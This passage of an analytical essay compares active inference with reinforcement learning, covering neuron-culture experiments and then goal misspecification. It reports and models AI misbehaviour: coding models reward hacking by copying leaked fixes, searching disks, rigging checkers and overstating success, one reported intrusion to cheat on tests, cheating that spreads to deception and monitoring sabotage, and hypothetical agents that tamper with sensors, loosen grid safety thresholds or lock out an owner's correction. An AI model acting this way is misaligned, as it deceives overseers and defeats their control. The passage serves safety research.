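### Separating two hidden signals

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023), again coauthored by Friston, reports a stronger test of free energy minimization in neurons, this time without a game. The researchers gave cultures of rat neurons a problem like following two voices in a noisy room. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, once a second. For half of the 32 stimulating electrodes, each pulse followed the first source with a probability of 75 percent and the second with a probability of 25 percent. For the other half, the probabilities were reversed.

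Across 100 sessions of about four minutes each, some neurons came to respond mainly when the first source was on, and others when the second was on. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in synaptic plasticity reduced this specialization, which is good evidence that the cells were learning.

The team then fitted a simple mathematical model of a neural network to the responses in the first ten sessions. In this model, the connection strengths correspond to the likelihood, and the neurons' firing thresholds correspond to the prior probability that a source is on. Without using any later recordings, the researchers forecast how the connections would change if each change went in the direction that reduces variational free energy fastest. Even in the last session, the error in the forecast connection strengths was below 4 percent.

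They also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable. In the model, this is equivalent to expecting the sources to be on 80 or 20 percent of the time, when they were really on half the time. The model predicted that either change would disrupt learning, and both did.

Isomura and colleagues present these forecasts as an answer to the complaint that the free energy principle can describe any data and so cannot be falsified. The forecasts could have been wrong, but the team had already shown mathematically that any network of this type whose activity and connections lower a shared cost is also minimizing some variational free energy. The success therefore supports their model of how neurons fire and change their connections. The free energy description follows from that model, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the free energy account and an account based on synaptic plasticity.

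The experiment also tested perception, not action. The neurons' activity had no effect on what they received next, and no response counted as a success or a failure. The researchers found counterparts of a discrete active inference agent's likelihood (A) and starting belief (D), but not of its preferences (C).

### A search through 1,296 settings

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the largest attempt so far to train cultures toward a goal. The team used human neurons to steer a simulated agent toward food on a six-by-six grid. A sensor indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The software converted this reading into a pulse rate and stimulated the center of the chip at that rate. It then compared activity in three outer regions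 to decide whether the agent moved forward, turned left or turned right.

The researchers varied six settings, such as the highest pulse rate, the current and the speed of play. They tested 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours and identified 12 with which the cultures consistently learned.

An ordinary reward determined the feedback. The culture gained 2 points for reaching food, lost 0.2 for hitting a wall, and for any other move received a reward equal to the change in the strength of the smell. It then received regular bursts at 100 Hz if the reward was positive and random pulses if it was zero or negative. Zhou and colleagues made the two signals equal in duration and current, both of which differed in the Pong experiment, but the signals still differed in rate and location as well as predictability. Because the team used the same feedback rule throughout, the experiment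 tested ways of giving neurons information about the world and doesn't show which property of the feedback caused them to learn.

With so many combinations, some would look good by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by shortlisting 64 from the first stage and testing each one four more times on other cultures. Together, the 12 winners make up every combination of a few values, all with the highest current and the same minimum pulse rate. Winners that had succeeded by chance would probably have been scattered across the search space. But their similarity also means that they are variations on one successful setup and don't count as 12 independent findings.

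Selection still affects the size of the reported effect, because the team chose the best performers from the second stage and measured their learning on the same trials. Among the top 1 percent, the culture's action matched the sensor's direction 39 percent of the time in the first episode and 53 percent in the fifth (chance would give 33 percent). Among the top 10 percent, the match rate rose only from 35 to 42 percent. New trials with the 12 winning combinations would give a fairer estimate.

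One control has the same limitation. When the researchers reassigned the three output regions to different actions in recordings of the best performers, the improvement disappeared. But they had chosen these recordings for scoring well under the original assignment, so a worse result under the others was likely anyway. Chips without cells did far worse than chance, which is stronger evidence that the neurons contributed. The timing of the improvement also suggests learning. Choosing trials by total score should raise scores in all five episodes about equally, but performance rose mainly toward the end.

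Zhou and colleagues also report that the cultures outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning program that uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. The cultures' best scores were 1.18 times the DQN's in one episode of 150 steps and 1.25 times the DQN's in five episodes of 30 steps each. The team tuned the DQN by trying about 9,500 settings. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures. With up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75 percent of the maximum score.

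This comparison covers only one algorithm, trained on very little experience. Deep Q-networks usually need many interactions, and this one could learn from each only once. The sensor had three readings and the agent had three actions, so a table of nine values could cover every combination. The researchers left out methods that use such tables because they wanted a baseline with more complex learning dynamics. An engineer who only wanted to find the food quickly would probably start with a table, so the result doesn't show that neurons learn this task faster than a computer can.

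### Doom, linked cultures and organoids

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, the 1993 shooting game. In *doom-neuron*, the documentation for the code, the independent researcher Sean Cole describes pairing the neurons with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A trained encoder turned the game's images into stimulation, and a trained decoder turned the resulting spikes into actions. The game's rewards determined how the software was trained and what feedback the neurons received.

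It is hard to tell where the learning took place, because the culture was connected to two trainable programs. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, highlights Cole's own warning that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning it starts choosing the actions itself. In the documentation, this warning concerns a more complex decoder that is off by default. Cole says the video used a simple linear decoder, and that learning stopped when he replaced the neurons' spikes with random ones or removed them.

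That test shows that the spikes carried useful information, but not that the neurons learned. Even a culture that never changed could pass a signal from the encoder to the decoder, and replacing its spikes would remove that signal. Cole also froze the encoder and found that the reward still improved. This is better evidence, although a decoder that was still training could have produced the improvement. A more decisive test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder and compare normal cultures with cultures given a drug that blocks plasticity, like the one in the rat experiment.

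*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) repeated Cole's replacement test using only software. In the largest set of runs, the agent passed a chosen score in 27 percent of episodes with the signal intact, compared with 7 percent with random input and 8 percent with none. Buntz concludes that the decoder was not solely responsible for the agent's performance. Because these runs included no living cells, the better scores can't have come from biological learning. The results suggest that the software can improve by itself when a structured signal passes through it.

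Cortical Labs has also linked 15 of its biological computers into a system called HIVE. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked cultures divided tasks and did better on learning tests. According to MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026), the network outperformed individual units and helps overcome the variability of single cultures, an obstacle also seen in the experiments with Pong and digits. But pooling cultures can improve performance regardless of why the feedback works, so HIVE's success is not evidence that neurons avoid surprise.

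Other researchers use organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. Yaron and colleagues report that Robbins and colleagues trained organoids of mouse cortex on the cart-pole task, extending goal-directed training to a different kind of tissue. McRae (2026) reports in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* that human forebrain organoids distinguished Braille characters with up to 83 percent accuracy when researchers combined several organoids. The Braille task, like the separation of two sources, tests what neural tissue can recognize.

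### Where the neurons' goal came from

The neurons adapted without anyone adjusting their connections directly, and Cortical Labs writes on its website that they "taught themselves how to play Pong." But people chose the goal of hitting the ball and built it into the feedback rule by deciding which events the software would follow with noise. The free energy account implies that the same cells should learn to miss the ball under the opposite rule.

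The designer of an active inference agent can write a preference prior stating that a lit lamp is desirable, but the DishBrain researchers could not write "hit the ball" into a culture. They assumed that the cells already favored predictable input, and built a world in which the cells could get it by hitting the ball. The mountain-car researchers similarly shaped the landscape to teach their agent where to go. But the DishBrain researchers had to guess what the neurons preferred, and the learning could have a different cause.

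In practice, the feedback rule serves as a reward function. Zhou and colleagues made this explicit by calculating a numerical reward and using its sign to choose the stimulation. The experiments do not show that a culture keeps the goal once the feedback stops. The Pong cultures seemed to start over each session, while the rule in the software stayed the same.

A feedback rule can also train a behavior slightly different from the one its designers want. In the food-finding task, an agent that turns toward the food without moving gets no closer to it, so the smell stays equally strong, the reward is zero, and the culture receives random noise for a correct turn. The culture can receive the regular signal only after a forward move. Zhou and colleagues found that the cultures improved mainly by using the forward action better, as would be expected under this rule.

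## How a wrong goal fails in reward learners and in prediction-driven agents

The feedback rule that gave neurons noise for a correct turn is a small example of a wrongly specified goal. Both a reward and a preference prior can be wrongly specified, and the consequences depend partly on how the agent uses the goal.

The best evidence of how a wrong goal fails in reward learners comes from language models that companies have trained with reinforcement learning to write software. The evidence for active inference agents is mostly arguments, worked examples and small simulations.

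### Goals that leave something out

A coding model in training typically receives an old copy of a software project and a description of a bug, then gets a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. This reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the repair. If the project's files still contain the fix that programmers later wrote, a model that copies it gets the same reward as one that works it out, and training reinforces the copying. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

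Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collected recent measurements for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of advanced AI. They include these:

| Evaluator | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an independent evaluator | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | The model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts |
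| Cursor, a maker of coding tools | 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair software | The model retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successes |
| Anthropic, the maker of Claude | Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of web research | The model tried 18 times to recover the answer key and succeeded twice |

These rates apply to particular tasks, often hard ones, and Cursor used another AI model to judge the attempts. But cheating is common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found the highest rate of cheating among the public models it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

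Asking a model not to cheat helps little. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts under the original prompt and in 70 percent when the prompt added "Please do not reward hack." It cheated in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scores the work. Rogero reports that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the episodes with cheating, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

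Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for leaked answers even when there are none. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, three times each, after removing all later fixes from the projects' histories and blocking the network. Nearly every model searched for leaked answers anyway. Many began with the project's history, moved on to deleted records in its storage, and finally searched the whole disk. On the ten tasks from two of the projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for leaked answers in nine and Kimi K2.7 Code in none, apart from a search of installed packages that Gui counts as ordinary work for that task. Gui concludes that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui didn't observe how any of the models were trained.

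Claude Opus 4.8 almost never cheated in Gui's test, although Cursor had found the same model retrieving most of its successful fixes. Both results can be right, because Gui's test left nothing to retrieve, and Gui counted a routine look through the full project history as honest. A model that copies fixes it comes across but doesn't search for them could score well in Gui's test and badly in Cursor's.

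An active inference agent would have a similar incentive to copy. Suppose its preference prior gives passing the tests a probability of 0.99. A copied fix would pass with probability 0.99, and the agent's own repair with probability 0.6. Copying then has a risk of 0 and repairing has a risk of 1.18, so if the plans are otherwise equal, the agent considers copying about 3.2 times as probable as repairing. Curiosity wouldn't prevent this, because reading the leaked fix also resolves the agent's uncertainty about the bug.

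The designer could add a preference against copying, just as the designer of a reward learner could subtract reward for it. Either fix needs an observation or state that distinguishes a copied repair from an original one. So far, active inference agents have shown this failure only in small simulations, such as the mountain car that tried to stop on a slope because its preference was highest there.

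### Warming the thermometer

A designer who wants a room at 21 degrees may give the agent a preference for a thermometer reading of 21. The agent could satisfy that preference by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same problem for reward learners. It distinguishes changing the reward function from feeding it false information. In its example of the second, a hypothetical self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

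Reward learners have done both. Rogero describes an early case in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball instead hovered in front of it, fooling the person watching. Rogero also quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models that planned, during training, to make a checking function always return "true". In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

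Suppose the preference prior assigns a probability of 0.99 to a thermometer reading of 21. Running the boiler would produce that reading with a probability of 0.8, and switching on a lamp beside the thermometer would produce it with a probability of 0.99. The boiler plan has a risk of 0.43 and the lamp plan has a risk of 0. If the plans are otherwise equal, the agent assigns a probability of 0.61 to using the lamp.

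Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme version of this. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change its observations in any way. They ask what four idealized agents would do with it:

| Agent | What it values | How it uses the box |
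|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward forever |
| Goal seeker | Observations that meet a goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Learning about the world | Doesn't use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau show that a reinforcement learner will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where rewards run from 0 to 1 and r is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that averages 0.5 has to be more than 67 percent sure, and one that averages 0.9 more than 91 percent. Earning more reward without the box therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

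The prediction seeker resembles a surprise minimizer without a fixed preference, and the box lets it create a dark room wherever it is. An active inference agent with preferences over observations is closer to the goal seeker. Its information term also makes it partly like the knowledge seeker, which avoids the box because output it programmed itself teaches it nothing about the world outside. But the information term is only part of the score and shrinks as the agent learns, so a strong preference for certain observations could easily outweigh it.

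Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume agents with unlimited computing power. No one has reported an active inference agent tampering with its own sensors. Most of the agents described so far could not have done so, because their designers gave them no action like switching on the lamp.

### Preferences about the room itself

The obvious remedy is to specify the preference over the room's temperature, a hidden state, instead of over the reading. Suppose the designer gives a warm room a preferred probability of 0.99, and the agent's model correctly predicts only a 10 percent chance that the room will be warm if the agent uses the lamp. The lamp plan now has a risk of 3.82. The boiler's risk is still 0.43 if it warms the room 80 percent of the time, so the probability of using the lamp falls from 61 to 3 percent.

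Reinforcement learning has a similar remedy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its raw observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes a related proposal, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and then scores the states in that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about how they are, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

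The remedy depends on the model. Suppose the heating agent's model has a state for the room's temperature but none for local heat around the thermometer. The agent switches on the lamp while exploring, sees a reading of 21, and infers that the room is warm. After a few repetitions, it learns that the lamp warms the room. It now predicts that the lamp plan will lead to a warm room with a probability of 0.99, so the risk returns to 0 and the probability of using the lamp to 61 percent. This time the agent is trying to warm the room rather than produce a false reading, but the room is just as cold.

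A second thermometer across the room would expose the error, because the model would predict 21 there and the reading would be lower. With more sensors, this mistake is harder to make, but they can't rule out every cause that a model omits.

Hibbard accepts that when an agent learns its own model, the designer has to describe the goal before knowing what the model will contain, and then rely on the description matching something in it. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard shows that the approach avoids self-delusion in two examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. He adds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an inaccurate model can cause simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

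*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) found that preferences over states helped an agent avoid dead ends with less planning, but it warns that a designer may not know enough to specify those preferences.

### Wishful inference

If an agent's preferences are part of the same probability model as its beliefs, they can change what it believes. Suppose a heating agent thinks its boiler has a 50 percent chance of working. If the agent turns on the heating, a working boiler produces a warm room 90 percent of the time and a broken one 10 percent of the time. The designer gives a warm room a preferred probability of 0.9, and the software multiplies this preference into the model as if it were evidence about the future. The agent reasons backward from the preferred warm room and concludes that the boiler has an 82 percent chance of working, although it hasn't checked the boiler.

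Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, compare two formulations, only one of which lets preferences affect what the agent believes under a given policy. In the usual formulation, preferences enter only through expected free energy, so they don't have this effect. In the alternative, called generalized free energy, preferences are explicitly part of the generative model. The agent treats future observations as hidden variables, and its preferences shift its beliefs about them toward the outcomes it wants. Because inference also runs backward in time, this can affect its beliefs about earlier states.

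Parr and Friston regard the optimism as useful and compare it to optimism in people. They point out that the agent's score includes a penalty for distorting its beliefs, so the agent still favors policies that lead naturally to preferred outcomes. In the boiler example, the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule measures how well a plan fits the preference without distortion. It is 0.50 if the agent just turns on the heating and 0.82 if an engineer first makes sure the boiler works, so the agent would still call the engineer if the call cost nothing. But a person or another program might read the figure of 82 percent and skip the repair.

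Millidge and colleagues say that biased belief is a general feature of active inference and that it contaminates an accurate model with values. This criticism fits generalized free energy and early agents that had a single model for everything, such as the temperature seeker. It is less accurate for standard discrete agents like those of Torresan and colleagues, which keep their preferences in the score for policies.

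The evidence for wishful inference in active inference comes from simulations. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) deliberately produced wishful inference in an agent to model human optimism. They gave the agent a likelihood biased toward good outcomes and made it very confident in that likelihood. They also simulated how exposure to bad events during development could remove the optimism.

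An ordinary reinforcement learner has no direct equivalent of this problem, because the reward isn't part of its model of the world. The closest counterpart occurs in the version of control as inference where the agent infers that it will be lucky, and Levine's correction removes the problem.

A pure predictor can draw false conclusions from its own actions even without a preference. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a model trained on records of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The model correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. When it has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, it picks one at random and then treats its choice as evidence. It predicts with certainty that the prize is in the chosen box, and it is wrong half the time. To avoid this, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions,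 which carry no information about where the prize was.

When a deployed coding agent reports success after a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the agent misjudged its work or gave a misleading report because training rewarded such reports. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, an AI research organization, examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases.

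Behavior alone can't always reveal whether an agent has an inflated belief or a strong desire. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, describe a way to change an expected-reward maximizer's beliefs and desires together without changing any of its choices. For each outcome with probability p and value u, one version of the change is

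new probability ∝ (1 + u) × p

new value = u / (1 + u)

Suppose an agent gives a plan a 50 percent chance of success, and values success at 1 and failure at 0. Its beliefs and values then change, so that it gives the plan a 67 percent chance of success and values success at 0.5. If its beliefs about every plan change by the same rule, it ranks all plans as before. To tell whether such an agent is optimistic, an engineer must therefore examine its beliefs and preferences directly and compare the beliefs with what happens.

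### Goals that carry over wrongly to new situations

A network trained by reinforcement learning may not pursue the reward, or what the designer meant by it, once conditions change. For example, *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models in an environment where they could cheat, and the habit carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of cheating on HumanEval rose from 3 percent before the training to 38 percent afterward.

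Models that learn to cheat can also develop other unwanted behavior. Rogero reports that models studied by Anthropic became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research when they learned to cheat on coding tasks. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so an evaluator who tested only casual conversation would have missed it.

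In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure what a model pursues. They gave models different beliefs about what a grader, a user or a developer prefers and measured how the models' behavior changed. Some preferences concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat adjusted its style to the grader much more than the original did. Rogero reports that OpenAI's o3 strongly favored the grader over people, and did so more as training went on.

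A designer can look up an active inference agent's goal in a table. This is an advantage over trained networks, whose goals researchers have to infer from experiments like these. But each entry in the table is only as meaningful as the state it refers to.

In an example from Rogero, researchers found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognize which hospital took the scan, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Suppose an active inference agent used this network to define a state called "pneumonia" and preferred patients not to have it. The agent could lower its risk by sending patients for scans at a hospital with few cases. Anyone reading the preference table would still find the correct goal. Researchers observed the labeling error in ordinary supervised learning, but its consequence for an active inference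 agent is hypothetical.

A reader checking an agent's goal would also have to look beyond the preference table, C. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) groups C with two other settings that affect what an agent pursues: a prior that favors some policies regardless of their outcomes, and the precision parameter that multiplies the policies' scores. The paper calls the division between these "value" parameters and the "belief" parameters "somewhat artificial". An agent with a harmless C could still act badly if its prior strongly favored a harmful policy.

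The table is also less informative if the agent doesn't plan with it. Shin and colleagues, for example, turned a preference prior into a reward and trained a network on that reward. Like any other reinforcement learner, such a network can learn the wrong goal, even though the preference is easy to read.

### How hard the agent pushes

A small error in a goal becomes more serious when a capable agent optimizes the goal as far as it can. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Its reward increases,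 but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes to the code would be unlikely to cause anything so bad.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain to be safe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D[V ‖ v]

V is the lowest average value the designer will accept, on a scale where 1 is best and most possible outcomes are near 0. The symbol v is roughly the value that would result if a capable agent maximized an arbitrary reward, with a margin for variation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The symbol a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, calculated for the outcome where that chance is highest.

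If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the reward must then contain at least 4 billion bits of information, or half a gigabyte, which a company could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the figure to be far larger for a coding agent, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of acceptable outcomes. Their pessimism therefore depends on good outcomes being extremely rare among all possible outcomes.

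The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the researchers argue that the required information may still be enormous. Both theorems concern a fixed reward and an agent that fully maximizes it. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far such results apply to deployed models, which no longer train and don't explicitly maximize anything.

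Evidence is mixed on whether more capable current models cheat more often. Rogero cites one study in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for GPT models, and another that found the same pattern, except for Claude models. In a third study, more capable models cheated less. Rogero finds clearer evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

Matching a distribution can restrain an agent in a way that maximizing a reward doesn't. Suppose the grid has no outages in 90 percent of months, and loosening the thresholds would raise this to 99.9 percent. An agent that earns reward for each month without an outage will loosen them. An active inference agent's choice depends on the preferred probability of such a month:

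| Preferred probability | Risk of normal operation | Risk with looser thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |

If the designer asks for 90 percent reliability, the agent already has what it prefers, and loosening the thresholds would make its score worse. Once the preferred probability exceeds about 96 percent, the agent favors loosening them. A sharp preference removes the restraint, as expected, because active inference has been proven to become reward maximization in the limit of large β. The designer therefore has to know what the grid can achieve safely and ask for no more than that, even though few people would think a request for 99 percent reliability is dangerous.

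Even with a modest preference, the restraint may favor the wrong outcomes. It comes from the same preference for variety that made the agent gamble, and varied outcomes aren't necessarily safe or ordinary. Marklund and colleagues analyze an agent that is restrained differently. It maximizes the proxy reward minus its divergence from a mix of policies that do reasonably well without any knowledge of the environment. They prove that with the right amount of restraint, even a crude reward can make this agent do better than those policies, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

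The designer of an active inference agent could get a similar penalty by building the preference prior from records of normal operation. If P₀ is the recorded distribution of outcomes and R is the reward, the prior would be

P\*(o) ∝ P₀(o) exp(βR(o))

The agent's risk then includes its divergence from normal operation. If the records include the threshold settings and imply a one-in-a-million probability of a change to them, a plan that changes them has a penalty of 13.8, far more than any difference in the table. If the records omit the settings, changing them has no penalty.

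Reinforcement learning can use the same protection, and Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep language models close to their original versions during training. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether preferences should be expressed as a desired distribution, since control as inference and utility-based methods don't need one. A desired distribution helps restrain the agent if it is based on safe operation, because it gives the agent a reason to stay close to safe operation that a distribution calculated from a reward alone doesn't.

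### The missing record for active inference

Laboratories and independent evaluators have tested reward-trained models in thousands of runs with real opportunities to cheat, and have published how often the models cheated. Nobody has done this for active inference agents, so the small number of reported failures is weak evidence that these agents are safe.

This is partly because active inference agents, such as the robot arm with its 64 movements, have had few ways to cheat. A model that edits a software project has more, since it can read the project's history, search the disk and rewrite the tests.

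Even when an agent has a real opportunity to cheat, it takes many trials to show that it rarely does. Gui ran each model 60 times. If an agent never cheated in 60 independent runs, its true rate of cheating could still be almost 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The simulations of active inference often used ten runs or fewer per condition.

As a small first test, researchers could give an active inference agent a boiler and a lamp placed beside its thermometer, and count how often it used the lamp. They could compare preferences over thermometer readings with preferences over the room's temperature, and supply an accurate model in some runs while making the agent learn one in others. As a control, they could use a reinforcement learner with the same sensors, actions and planning ability. They could then check the agent's recorded beliefs to see whether it used the lamp because it preferred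 the resulting reading or because it wrongly inferred from the reading that the room was warm.

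## Arguments that active inference agents would be safer by design

The claim that active inference agents would be safer rests on their design, since no one has yet given them real opportunities to cheat. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) makes this case at length. Wen, who works at IBM, argues that developers usually have to infer an AI system's goals from its behavior, so they may discover a wrong goal only after it has caused harm. An active inference agent would instead keep its beliefs and preferences in separate places where people could read them. Wen also argues that minimizing surprise would make the agent averse to risk and responsive to correction.

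Wen doesn't think current active inference agents offer all of this. Wen argues that in a complex environment, a numerical table of preferences is as hard to interpret as the weights of a neural network, and proposes replacing the numbers with sentences.

### Tables written in words

Wen's agent has the four usual components, and a large language model writes and interprets them. The examples concern ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming colored grids:

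| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Likelihood (A) | A symmetric pattern should have matching cells across its diagonal |
| Transitions (B) | The "rotate" operation turns a pattern 90 degrees clockwise |
| Preferences (C) | Satisfy every test case and keep the solution simple |
| Starting beliefs (D) | Most puzzles involve geometric changes that keep the core pattern |

The language model drafts several plans and ranks them twice in words, once by weighing information against preferred outcomes and once by weighing ambiguity against risk. The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, so Wen treats agreement between the rankings as a check on the reasoning. This check is weak because the same model produces both rankings, and a bad forecast would distort both.

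Many such agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Each agent passes preferences to the agents below it and reports prediction errors to those above. Wen argues that mistakes could not spread upward without a higher agent's approval, and that several agents could check important decisions. The designers would also put unchangeable safety constraints in the agents' prompts.

The constraints are reliable only if agents pass them on accurately. If each of five levels has a 95 percent chance of preserving a constraint's meaning, the constraint reaches the bottom intact 77 percent of the time. The design also lets a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences when prediction errors persist. This might help with a puzzle that needs a fresh approach, but it also allows one program to set another's goals.

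The limits on resources are similarly informal. Wen imagines an agent that postpones a puzzle after using 15 minutes and a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Wen expects agents to learn this restraint, but a learned habit is less dependable than a limit enforced by the surrounding software, and such a limit could apply to any kind of agent.

Wen has built none of this and calls the work conceptual. The paper proposes experiments on ARC to measure whether agents accept feedback during a task, whether they drift from their original constraints, and how readable their reasoning is. Wen also warns that reasoning in language may require too much computation and that large hierarchies may be hard to coordinate.

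### What a reader of the goals would learn

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, argue that even an ordinary active inference agent is unusually easy to explain, because an observer can look up its beliefs, its preferences and the score it gave each plan. If the agent behaves strangely, they say, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or model, because its decision rule always minimizes expected free energy. That rule guarantees only that the agent acts sensibly by the standards of its own model. An agent could pass this kind of inspection with a mislabeled state, such as one labeled "pneumonia" that actually represents scans from a particular hospital.

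In Wen's design, the observer must also trust the language model to act on the sentences. Wen raises this problem with Constitutional AI, a method of training language models to follow written principles. A model trained this way may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with its behavior. Wen argues that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees depend on computing the formulas correctly, though, and in Wen's design a language model estimates them in words.

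A reward learner that planned with an explicit world model and a written reward function could be just as readable as an active inference agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty and exploration with added components. It argues that the advantage of active inference is having a single objective and no separate layer of reward design. That may simplify the engineering, but someone still has to choose the agent's preferences.

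Engineers may also be able to learn what an agent believes without inspecting its components. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that if an agent keeps choosing well when the mechanisms around it change, it must contain a causal model of them. Engineers who know the agent's goal can infer that model from its choices. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the relevant parts of the environment, so it would not apply to most robots.

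### Caution under uncertainty

An active inference agent represents its uncertainty explicitly, which could help it recognize when to ask a person or look again. But it can be uncertain only about possibilities its model includes, which is why the heating agent could become confident that a lamp had warmed the room.

Uncertainty also doesn't make an agent careful. *Math for AI safety* points out that an active inference agent values learning in addition to its preferences about the world. Valuing learning can lead the agent into danger.

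Suppose a robot finds an unmarked switch that either always damages a machine or never does, and it considers the two equally likely. Pressing the switch once would settle the question, which is worth ln 2 = 0.69 in information. Let p be the preferred probability of damage. If the robot leaves the switch alone, nothing happens and its risk is −ln(1 − p). The scores are:

| Preferred probability of damage | Press | Leave alone |
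|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.11 |

The robot presses the switch whenever p is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. A reward maximizer whose reward is the logarithm of the preferred probability would leave the switch alone for any p below one half, because pressing it can't improve the outcome. A curiosity bonus could make the reward maximizer press it too. The active inference agent's caution therefore comes from a strong preference against damage, and a reward learner can have the same preference.

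The claim about correction has a similar weakness. Suppose a heating agent gives 21 degrees a preferred probability of 0.9 and 17 degrees a probability of 0.1, and its owner is about to change the target to 17. Each step at 17 degrees has a risk of 2.3 under the agent's current preferences, compared with 0.1 at 21 degrees. If the agent can foresee the change and lock the control panel, it has a reason to do so. To welcome the change, it would need a hidden state for what the owner wants, a preference for the owner getting it, and a model that treats the owner's instructions as evidence about it. A reward learner with the same three features would also welcome the change.

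### Agents that share beliefs

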